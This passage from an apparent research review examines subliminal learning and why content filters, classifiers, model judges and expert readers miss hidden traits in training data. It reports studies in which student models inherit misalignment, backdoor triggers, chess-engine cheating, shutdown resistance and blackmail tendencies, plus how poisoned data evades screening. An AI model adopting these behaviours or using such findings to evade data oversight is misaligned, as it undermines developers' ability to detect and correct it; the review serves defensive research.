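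Tang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They used families of small models that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their pre-training text, or the text itself. They trained many students on numbers generated by teachers that favored a particular animal, then counted the students that assigned that animal a higher probability than every control student did. The results below are for Pythia models and for pairs of Pythia and OLMo.

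| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial random weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial random weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

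Transfer between different models does happen, since chance would very rarely produce so many students above every control. The gain is usually small, but it reached 61.1 points in one pair of Pythia models with different initial weights and text order. The strongest Pythia results often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability to predict text. The OLMo students lost almost none of that ability, and transfer between different OLMo models was also weak.

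The signal seems to take different forms in different models, so results from small models such as Pythia may not carry over to others. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. This kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had lost most of the effect when they shuffled a teacher's numbers across its answers in GPT-4.1 nano, a much larger model.

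Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies token probabilities for it (as with Nemotron 3 Ultra). Under this method, Pythia-160M passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues compared versions saved during pre-training and found that the ability to pass on a trait and the ability to acquire one develop separately. A teacher that cannot influence a copy of its own base model may therefore still influence another student.

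On-policy distillation also transferred traits between different models more often. The bear preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The researchers had screened the text for words related to bears, but the teacher's probabilities still covered those words. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding animal names from the training error nearly eliminated the transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, so the trait passed between these two models mostly through the probabilities for animal names. Those probabilities are meaningful, but a screen of the text would miss them.

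Meaning also seems to explain why preferences cross between model families more easily through ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues (2026) had teacher models with a hidden preference, such as one for Catholicism, answer everyday instructions, and filtered out answers that referred to it. The preference still passed to other model families. Feng and colleagues report later findings that judges and readers could often identify the preference from the data. They themselves found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one row in 200.

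The clearest transfer between unrelated models comes from data that no trait-carrying teacher wrote. Developers often train models on preference data, which is pairs of answers with one marked as better. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) showed that certain subsets of existing preference data can give a model a trait that seems unrelated to the pairs, and that different models pick up the same trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* extends this result to flattery and misalignment. In that paper, training on selected subsets of 25,000 pairs out of 740,000 increased the intended trait in four unrelated models, compared both with the models before training and with training on random pairs. Using a student from a different model family therefore protects well against the signal in numbers a teacher generates, but not against this effect.

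### Misalignment, skills and hidden triggers

Most of what researchers know about how rank, prompts and model families affect transmission comes from experiments on favourite animals, with a few on trees, colours and bands. Animal preferences are convenient to study because a single word in an answer reveals them. These experiments don't establish whether the same settings affect the transmission of misalignment.

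Misalignment passes from teacher to student under several kinds of training. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made teacher models misaligned by training them on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The teachers then trained students on harmless prompts, with each student starting from the same aligned model as its teacher. The models were Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Misalignment passed when students trained on the teacher's text, and more strongly when they also learned from its probabilities. It also passed under on-policy distillation. The prompts and text affected how much misalignment the student acquired, while the teacher determined which kinds of task showed it most.

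Dubiński and colleagues tested whether traits more complicated than a preference can pass between models that share a base model. A letter-counting teacher raised a Qwen student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, while the control student scored 26.6%. A different LoRA set-up raised the student's accuracy to 59.8%. No system prompt they tried got the untrained model above 29.8%, so the student's improvement was more than a simple instruction could produce.

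They also gave a teacher a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. This teacher answered in French when a question contained a female name. Students saw only number sequences and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, but afterwards they answered in French to 23.5% of questions with female names and to none with male names. Training on the written numbers alone required 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000 and gave a weaker result, 8.5% at the end of training. When Feng and colleagues repeated the main experiment, ranks 3 to 8 worked best and full fine-tuning passed on nothing at any learning rate. So rank 1 passes on the most for simple preferences, but not for every trait.

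In the case closest to real misconduct, Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat against a chess engine, for instance by overwriting the state of the game, and had it write number sequences. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for control students. With 64 games per student, the exact rate is uncertain, but all three students reached at least 50%. These students too trained on the teacher's probabilities, which are available only with direct access to the teacher and not to a developer who buys or downloads finished text.

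### Training at production scale

Dubiński and colleagues state that they have not established how much such transfer matters in production, and neither have the other experiments. The closest evidence comes from Cloud and colleagues, who used commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but small fine-tuning datasets. Askin and colleagues also cite a study of production training in which a model learned to exploit flaws in its scoring. Filtering out the episodes with these exploits did not eliminate misalignment in models trained on the rest. Askin and colleagues count this as subliminal learning, although the remaining episodes could have carried hints in their meaning.

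Some features of production training should strengthen the effect. Developers train on far more distinct examples than the 10,000 of a typical experiment, and Feng and colleagues found that more examples strengthened transfer at every rank. Distillation from a teacher's probabilities, which should also strengthen the effect, is common. Other features should weaken it. Production data comes from many sources, and transfer weakened when Feng and colleagues mixed clean answers into Draganov and colleagues' data. Transfer is also weak across models, as when a newly pre-trained model learns from its predecessor's text, but strong when a developer distils specialised copies of a model back into the same model.

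Later training may also undo what a student has picked up. Askin and colleagues found that training on aligned answers from almost any single area, or learning from an aligned teacher, restored alignment in students that had become misaligned this way.

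## What keyword filters, classifiers and readers miss

Content-based screening can work well when a developer wants to keep a body of knowledge out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with the biology behind bioweapons, using published research papers as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous documents. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered text and others on text from which filters had removed documents about the subject.

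The researchers then gave the models 868 multiple-choice questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43.2% right, and two filtered models got 34.7% and 33.9%. Guessing would give 25%. In a harder format, where the models could not compare the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

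### Keyword lists and trained classifiers

A keyword filter counts how many terms from a list appear in a document and rejects the document if the count reaches a threshold. To build their list, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had marked as relevant. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the relevant papers rather than in general biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms. About 8.4% of pre-training documents contained at least two, which was the threshold.

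The keyword list caught about 98% of the target documents (its recall), but only 44–58% of the documents it caught were targets (its precision), depending on the test set. The rest were harmless, which is unsurprising because an ordinary article about vaccines uses many of the same terms.

A recall of 98% is measured only on documents that experts or a language model had already labelled as targets, so it doesn't show that a filter would catch the owl numbers, which nobody would label that way.

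A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of using a keyword list. It gives each document a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer drops documents that score above a chosen threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small language model called ModernBERT on about 198,000 documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers also had a model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles, in case the classifier failed to recognise the subject in other formats.

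For one of the two filtered models, the classifier checked the documents that the keyword list had flagged in the final stage of pre-training. This cut the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%, without increasing the model's knowledge of the subject compared with using the keyword list alone. The classifier could take context into account, which a keyword count ignores, so it kept many harmless documents that the list would have removed. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

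The researchers set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so a document failed if any part of it scored just over 1%. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, set theirs at 0.939 when they removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. These thresholds do not show which filter was stricter, because each classifier has its own scale. Chen and colleagues compared thresholds by training models on the filtered data and testing them. At 0.939, accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%, and performance on other tests did not fall significantly.

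Lowering a classifier's threshold raises recall and reduces precision. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) targeted medical knowledge and found that even a poor classifier could work well at a low threshold, given enough pre-training. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents did less damage to related knowledge such as biology. After token filtering, the paper's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

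### Where removing documents falls short

Later training can teach a model what filtering kept it from learning. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance, and the computing time cost about $80 even for the largest model.

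Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. The data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues took their data from existing datasets and test questions, and they cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating those sources.

How much data an attacker needs also depends on what counts as recovery. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, judged by their answers to questions. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead measured how well a model predicts medical text. After only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, a filtered model with a billion parameters matched an unfiltered one. Actively suppressing medical knowledge throughout pre-training raised the amount needed to about 2.1 million tokens.

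O'Brien (2026) has since worried that *Deep Ignorance* painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. His concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Attackers can fine-tune such a model on the missing material or include that material in the prompt, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use information given in the prompt.

The Chinese company Moonshot filtered cybersecurity data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the measures. The filtered model still outscored Moonshot's previous model. Some of its remaining ability may come from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Anthropic cautions that some abilities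 with both harmful and legitimate uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

Other developers screen for fewer problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and explicit content from pre-training text, and leaves detecting individual harms to future work.

Filtering has been less reliable at removing dispositions than at removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. They suggest that developers can remove a precise scientific fact by removing the small set of documents it comes from. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic or to go along with a harmful request, and it can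 learn these tendencies from many kinds of text.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that filtering works better for whole scientific domains than for simple tendencies or niche topics. It also mentions a filter that was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The review lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

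In *No Safe Dose* (2026), an image generator trained only on images that had passed a safety filter still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. Further training on only safe images raised the rate to 25.3%. The paper argues that the unsafe output was not an artefact of the filter. The traits in subliminal learning are dispositions too, so the success with biology is weak evidence that a filter would stop them.

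### Embedding filters and model judges

An embedding filter compares texts by meaning. It converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer then drops any text whose similarity to known harmful examples exceeds a chosen threshold. This may catch a threat that avoids every word on a keyword list. But it would presumably miss number sequences from a teacher model that prefers owls, because their embeddings would be close to those of other number sequences and far from those of texts about owls. Wang and colleagues tested ways to predict a dataset's effect, and the keyword and semantic baselines both scored zero.

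A model judge is a language model that receives the text and written instructions and returns a verdict or a score. It needs no labelled training examples, and a developer can change what it looks for by rewriting the instructions. But it costs much more to run than a small classifier, so developers tend to use it on smaller datasets or as a second check.

Chen and colleagues compared a language-model judge with screens that need less compute, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given instructions describing the harmful content, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. The researchers had no real labelled documents, so they tested the screens on a model's answers to harmless and harmful exam questions.

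The ranking did not hold on real pre-training data. When the researchers added Claude as a second check after the small classifier, the resulting models had slightly more knowledge of the harmful subjects than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from those in the test, and that a prompt may not capture a nuanced definition of harm. They also read samples that their classifiers had flagged and found that they contained the kind of information they wanted to remove. This supports the classifiers' precision, but reading only flagged documents cannot show which harmful ones the classifiers missed.

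### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Gisler and colleagues ran the clearest test of what a strict judge misses in ordinary language. They gave a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, a system prompt telling it to love a certain animal, and had it faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as descriptions of how microscopes work. A student, which was a copy of the same model, trained on these paraphrases. A control student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no system prompt.

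GPT-4o-mini compared each paraphrase with its original and scored how faithful it was from 0 to 1. The researchers discarded every paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less. They also searched for a broad list of words associated with the animal, which for eagles included "sharp", "powerful" and "height". Each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and then answered each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times.

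To check the judge, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rescore samples of the paraphrases. It rejected about 2% of those that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. Many of the rejected paraphrases had small errors in grammar or wording, and the researchers found no systematic change in meaning. The rejection rate was about the same for the animal-loving teachers as for the neutral one, so ordinary paraphrasing errors are unlikely to explain a difference between their students.

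In a second version of the experiment, the teacher paraphrased sentences that disparaged its favourite animal, for instance by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how often each model named the animal.

| Animal and source text | Untrained model | Control student | Student of animal-loving teacher | Gain over control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dolphin, unrelated text | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 points |
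| Dolphin, disparaging text | 31.8% | 34.4% | 52.5% | 18.1 points |
| Eagle, unrelated text | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 points |
| Eagle, disparaging text | 14.0% | 13.5% | 26.3% | 12.8 points |
| Owl, unrelated text | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 points |
| Elephant, unrelated text | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 points |
| Wolf, unrelated text | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 points |

The gains for elephants and wolves were small but statistically significant, while the gain for owls could have been chance. Dogs and flies showed no effect in an earlier version of the experiment, which used a different paraphrasing instruction. The effect was strong only for the other two of the seven animals tested. The experiment with disparaging text used only those two, so it provides little evidence about animals in general.

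The teacher could soften the criticism when paraphrasing the disparaging sentences, and it occasionally did. One original sentence said that ecosystems would benefit if money went somewhere other than dolphins, but a paraphrase recommended redirecting funds towards dolphins. The researchers adapted GPT-5-mini's instructions to flag changes like this, then read the flagged samples. They found seven softened or reversed sentences for dolphins and two for eagles, or 0.3% and 0.1% of the accepted samples they checked. So few sentences are unlikely to have outweighed thousands of hostile ones.

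Raising the threshold would probably not have solved the problem. Most sentences have many faithful paraphrases, and a judge that checks fidelity should score them all highly. If the teacher's preference affects which faithful wording it chooses, the signal is in the pattern of choices across thousands of sentences, and no single sentence has to be wrong. The researchers also compared word frequencies and found nothing suspicious. For example, "wave" appeared five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, each time in a sensible context.

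Gisler and colleagues did not identify which wordings carried the preference, and no human reviewers systematically checked the paraphrases for fidelity. They also tested only one small model, using a teacher and student with the same weights. The result is therefore strong evidence that a fidelity judge can miss a preference, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to screen for than an accidental preference. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reports that poisoned training data survived all 11 data-level defences tested.

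### What expert readers can predict

Human readers aren't limited to a fixed list or numerical threshold, so they can notice problems that nobody thought to specify. Reading is too slow for a pre-training corpus, but a person can read a small fine-tuning dataset in full. Ye and colleagues tested whether reading the data helps, using datasets from their collection of ordinary-looking training data with surprising side effects.

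Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and showed each of them nine datasets of about 150 examples. The researchers had to predict which of eight behaviours each dataset would produce in a model trained on it. The options included resisting shutdown, acting distressed and behaving as if it were the nineteenth century. One of the nine datasets was an attention check whose examples openly displayed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who got it wrong. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets.

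The researchers guessed which of eight behaviours each dataset would produce, and were right 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. Chance was this high because many datasets produced several of the behaviours, and Ye and colleagues counted any of them as correct. They adopted this rule after the study, once they had discovered the additional effects. Under the original rule, which accepted only the behaviour each dataset was meant to produce, the researchers were right 21% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Under both rules, they did somewhat better than chance, but far too poorly to justify approving a dataset on their judgement alone.

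A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time on the same datasets and named the intended behaviour 57% of the time. Its other answers were usually that the dataset would make a model resist shutdown, which was true of 67% of the datasets. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading anything, would have got about 67% right, more than the human experts did. The 57% is therefore the better measure of what the model could detect in the data, and is still well above the experts' 21%.

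Ye and colleagues do not attribute the experts' poor results to a lack of effort. The experts spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset. They saw ten examples by default and asked for more in 35% of cases. A professional auditor might take longer and do better, but would not normally have a list of eight behaviours known to include at least one correct answer. Three frontier models given such a list all failed to name the intended behaviour for 20% of the 6,575 datasets in the full collection, although some of their answers may have named other behaviours that the datasets did produce.

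The collection includes difficult cases by design, so these figures do not measure how often reviewers miss side effects in everyday training data. The effects were often modest, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues trained on the same dataset again.

Many of these side effects probably come from the meaning of the examples, even if readers cannot see the connection. Ye and colleagues found the datasets using Qwen3 1.7B, then trained five other models on each one: Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B, and Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. In 72% of cases, the dataset made the intended behaviour more common in all five. More than 90% of the datasets worked in the Llama models, which come from a different developer. By contrast, number sequences from an animal-loving teacher rarely have much effect outside the teacher's own model family, so a signal specific to one model's weights is unlikely to explain most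 of this collection. If meaning is the cause, a more capable reader could detect it, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol did so much better than the researchers.

The effects that were hardest to predict carried over to other models less often. Of the datasets whose behaviour all three frontier models had identified, 84% affected all five other models, compared with 53% of those whose behaviour none had identified. Some of the least predictable effects may therefore depend on peculiarities of the original model, though weaker effects that still come from the data's meaning could produce the same pattern.

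## What a passed screen proves about a dataset

Passing every content filter does not show that a dataset is safe to train on. Content filters sort text by its meaning, but some effects of training data do not depend on meaning, so a dataset with such an effect can pass as easily as one without it.

### Testing the premises

Keyword lists, embedding filters and model judges sort text by meaning. Trained classifiers are less clear-cut, because they learn whatever separates their labelled examples, which could include patterns no reader would notice. But someone has to supply the labels, and people label a document by what they can see in it. A developer who already knew which number sequences came from a teacher model with a preference for owls could perhaps train a classifier to spot more of them, but would not need the classifier to discover that preference.

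The number experiments are the main evidence for the claim that some effects do not depend on meaning. A list of digits means the same thing whichever student model trains on it, yet one student comes to prefer owls and another, with different weights, does not. Hadley and Gultepe's noise experiment also supports the claim, because random changes to the weights made the transfer stronger.

Evidence from realistic training is harder to interpret. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that filtering unwanted behaviour out of fine-tuning data often works poorly. They studied a version of Google's Gemini after fine-tuning but before any reinforcement learning. It had habits that other models lacked, such as confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher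 model write the answers removed both habits, but deleting the prompts did not, evidently because the rest of the data was enough to teach them.

Subliminal learning is one of seven explanations that Engels and Nanda consider. Another is that mild examples of the behaviour slip past the filter, in which case a better filter could catch them. Engels and Nanda do not know which examples are responsible, so the fact that a filter fails is not in itself evidence that the data carries a signal unrelated to its meaning.

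The more often harmful datasets fail the screen, the stronger the evidence a pass provides. Suppose 10 of 100 datasets would make a student model misaligned. If the filter cannot detect any of the 10, all 100 datasets pass and the risk for a passed dataset is still 10%. If half of the harmful datasets also contain readable traces of the trait, and the filter catches those five, 95 datasets pass and 5 of them are harmful, so the risk falls to about 5%. That reduction is useful, but it does not prove that a passed dataset is safe, and in practice nobody knows how many datasets are harmful or what share of them the filter catches.

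This argument applies only to checks that go by content. The signal can still be detected in other ways. The prompt-reconstruction method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* recovered traits from both preference data and numbers.

### What a clean sample can bound

Developers cannot read a large dataset in full, but they can read a random sample. Suppose a reader checks 3,000 randomly chosen rows and flags none. If the reader would flag a share p of all the rows, the probability of flagging none in the sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the reader would flag less than about 0.1% of the dataset.

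Dividing 3 by the number of rows checked approximates the bound. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the reader would have to check about 30,000 rows and again flag none.

This bound is statistically sound, but it covers only the rows the reader would flag, not all the harmful ones. If the reader recognises half of the harmful rows, the bound on harmful rows doubles to 0.2%. If the reader recognises 1% of them, it rises to 10%. If the reader recognises none, as with the owl numbers, there is no bound, because the sample would come back clean even if every row carried the signal. Checking more rows wouldn't help, because the reader would miss the signal in those too.

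Even when the reader recognises every harmful row, a small share of a large dataset can be many rows. In experiments by Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, however much clean text surrounded them. A bound of 0.1% on a corpus of 10 million documents allows 10,000 poisoned ones. To lower the bound to 250 documents, a perfect reader would have to check about 120,000 and find no poisoned ones.

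凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study in which poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training text was enough to plant a backdoor. A clean sample of 3,000 cannot rule out poisoning at that rate. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor worked in 92.7% of triggered tests, and later training on clean data did not remove it. Each test counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

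Even if every document is filtered, enough poisoned text can get through to create a backdoor. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defences against backdoors, considers a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker who supplied 287 million poisoned tokens would get about 287,000 through, enough for a backdoor by the report's estimate. The 287 million tokens would make up only 0.00029% of the report's assumed corpus.

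### Harmless alone, harmful in a mixture

Much of the evidence suggests that whether a dataset is harmful depends on the student model and how it is trained, as well as on the data. The same numbers can affect one student but not another, or affect a student at one LoRA rank but not at another. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, found that the numbers with the most influence on a model's favourite animal differ between models, even those that share a training recipe but not a random seed or data order.

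A dataset's effect on a model doesn't have to come from any particular row. Lecture notes from a course at MIT describe a theory in which many weak correlations in fine-tuning data add up to a change in behaviour. On this view, the data brings out tendencies the model already had, which would explain why no single example looks wrong.

A dataset's effect also depends on the other data it is mixed with. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) added clean examples to datasets that had little effect on a student model by themselves. One dataset paired a system prompt asking the model to game a task's criteria with answers that did so. Developers use such prompts in training to stop bad behaviour from spreading to ordinary conversations.

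A student trained only on this dataset gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. After the researchers added clean examples, the rate rose to 15.7% under the same prompt but was 4.5% under an ordinary assistant prompt, so a test with ordinary prompts would have missed the change. When they added mathematics problems instead, the rate under the first prompt was 6.0%.

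Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation familiar from statistics. Someone who always eats prawns and peanuts together and always falls ill can't tell which food is to blame. If they then eat prawns alone several times and stay well, the peanuts become the likelier cause, even though none of the new meals contained any. In the same way, clean examples can settle which feature an ambiguous pattern in the other data goes with, and the student then learns a behaviour tied to that feature. Clarke and colleagues show that a simple regression model behaves this way. They treat the explanation as a hypothesis, and it doesn't account for the effect of the training method.

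Extra training does not seem to be the cause, because the misalignment runs all had the same number of steps, and training longer on the original data alone did not reproduce the effect in an experiment with number sequences. The result also extends beyond subliminal learning. A model trained on answers listing obsolete bird names, taken directly from a nineteenth-century book, adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its responses to certain prompts. When the training data also included modern bird names, the figure was 71.9%.

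Clarke and colleagues' experiments were small, though. They built the datasets themselves, fine-tuned two small language models, mostly with LoRA, and reported misalignment as the average of each run's highest rate. Clean data has often had the opposite effect. Schrodi and colleagues report nearly eliminating subliminal transfer by taking a quarter of the data from a teacher without the trait. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), mixing in harmless data made misalignment disappear from standard tests, but it returned in contexts resembling the original training data.

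One well-supported counterexample is enough to show that passing a screen does not certify a dataset as safe. A filter that examines rows one at a time gives the same result for a row whatever else is in the training set. If the row is harmless in one mixture and contributes to harm in another, that result is wrong for one of them. This would be true even if the filter detected meaning perfectly, so the objection is separate from the one about non-semantic signals. Two datasets that each pass a sound test may therefore still need testing together. This could matter in distillation from several specialised teachers, a common practice that Clarke and colleagues mention. If one teacher has an unwanted trait, the other teachers' text could act as the clean data, and the student might show the trait only in the affected teacher's subject.

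### What theorems about filters prove

Several theoretical papers prove that filters have limits, but they do not prove that training data cannot be screened. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that check a model's prompts or its answers. Its main theorem, which concerns prompts, applies to any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough. For each such source, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

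The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These cryptographic puzzles are quick to create but need at least a set amount of computation to solve. A harmful request hidden in one gets past a filter that lacks the time to solve it, but the model has enough time to solve it and carry out the request. If the model and the malicious user share a secret key, a weaker assumption is enough, and the result covers filters with far more computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem for filters that check answers.

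All of these are existence results, which show that some models defeat every efficient filter but not that the models in use do. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs are contrived. They conclude that no filter working from outside a model, without access to its weights, can guarantee safety in general. NIST, the US standards agency, has publicised a separate proof that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive prompt.

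Neither proof covers training data. A model can recover an instruction hidden in a prompt and act on it, whereas a row of training data only slightly changes the weights, and nobody has shown that ordinary training solves puzzles hidden in the rows. The theorem about answers doesn't cover synthetic data either, even though such data consists of a teacher's answers, because its proof constructs a measure of harm to fit the model and does not show that the effect on a student is such a measure. A developer screening training data also has the student's weights and enough compute to run the student, which removes the advantage on which the main theorem depends.

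One theorem does concern training data, and it is fairly encouraging. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule nobody but the attacker could work out, much as nobody can forge a digital signature without the key. It shows that an attacker cannot plant such a backdoor if information about the rule enters training only through the labels on the poisoned examples. Training that installs the rule has, in effect, learned it from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too.

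The defender needs the model's weights and enough examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. Kaneko's theorem does not cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to a secret rule or edit the weights directly. It is also about working out the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, so it offers little help to a developer who has a clean-looking dataset and no examples of bad behaviour. Nor does it apply to a general preference for owls, which has no trigger to work out.

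### What would defeat the argument

No theorem rules out certifying training data. The argument against it rests on experiments, so better evidence could overturn it. A developer could refute it by proving that non-semantic effects never arise under the training procedure in use. Using full fine-tuning or a teacher from another model family does not prove this, because some students have acquired traits under each. Showing that the conditions of the shared-weights theorem are not met does not prove it either, because those conditions are sufficient for transfer to begin but not necessary.

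A passed screen would also show that a dataset is safe if we could prove that every harmful signal leaves a readable trace, but the paraphrase experiments are evidence against this. A developer could instead train the student and show that its behaviour has not changed by more than a stated amount. That test would then provide the evidence for safety, whether or not the data had been screened.

Some certificates for training data do exist, but they rely on the training procedure, not on reading the data. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 sets of 100. They fine-tuned a small model on each set and let the 500 models vote on which tool to call. Each example belongs to only one set, so altering it can change at most one vote, whatever the alteration. If all 500 models agree,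 changing the result takes about 250 altered examples. For the median test question, the certificate covered nearly that many alterations, about 0.5% of the data.

With the guarantee, one answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel could remove most of the delay. Each model also learned from only 100 examples, and the vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Longer text is harder to protect. With 20 models trained on preference data, the best method guaranteed that about the first eight tokens of an answer would stay the same if an attacker altered one example, but only about one token if the attacker altered nine.

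The certificate makes no assumption about what the altered examples contain, so it covers non-semantic signals as well as visible ones. But it limits only the influence of a small number of examples. If a teacher with an unwanted trait wrote 200 of the 50,000 rows, those rows could not change the outcome of the vote on most test questions. If it wrote all 50,000, as in the owl experiment, all 500 models could acquire the trait and vote accordingly.

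## Predicting a dataset's effect with the model that will be trained on it

A non-semantic signal affects some students and not others, so a check for it has to involve the student. The developer already has the student's base model before training starts and can measure how it responds to the data. To predict the effect of training without running it, researchers have tried recording the model's activations as it processes the dataset, computing the direction in which training would push it, and searching for an instruction that would make it generate similar text.

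### Activations and gradients

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested a simple version of the idea. The base model reads each example in the dataset, and the researchers record its activations at every layer on the example's last token. They average these over the dataset, which gives one list of numbers per layer. They then ask the untrained model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the average to its activations while it answers. A scaling factor α sets how much they add:

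new activation = old activation + α × dataset average

If the model names pandas more often with the average added than without it, the method predicts that training on the dataset will make the model prefer pandas. The average works like a steering vector, but it comes from the training data rather than from a prompt about the trait.

Wang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-14B with four datasets, each meant to instil one preference. People and language models had screened each dataset for anything related to its preference. The table shows how often the model named each target.

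| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close. For Reagan, the method correctly predicted a rise, but of 12.6 points rather than the actual 89. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the rate fell sharply. Training on ordinary data also lowered the rate, to 0.8%, so fine-tuning itself evidently stopped the model from naming New York. Adding an average to the activations does not reproduce that effect. The model trained on the New York dataset did name the city slightly more often than the one trained on ordinary data.

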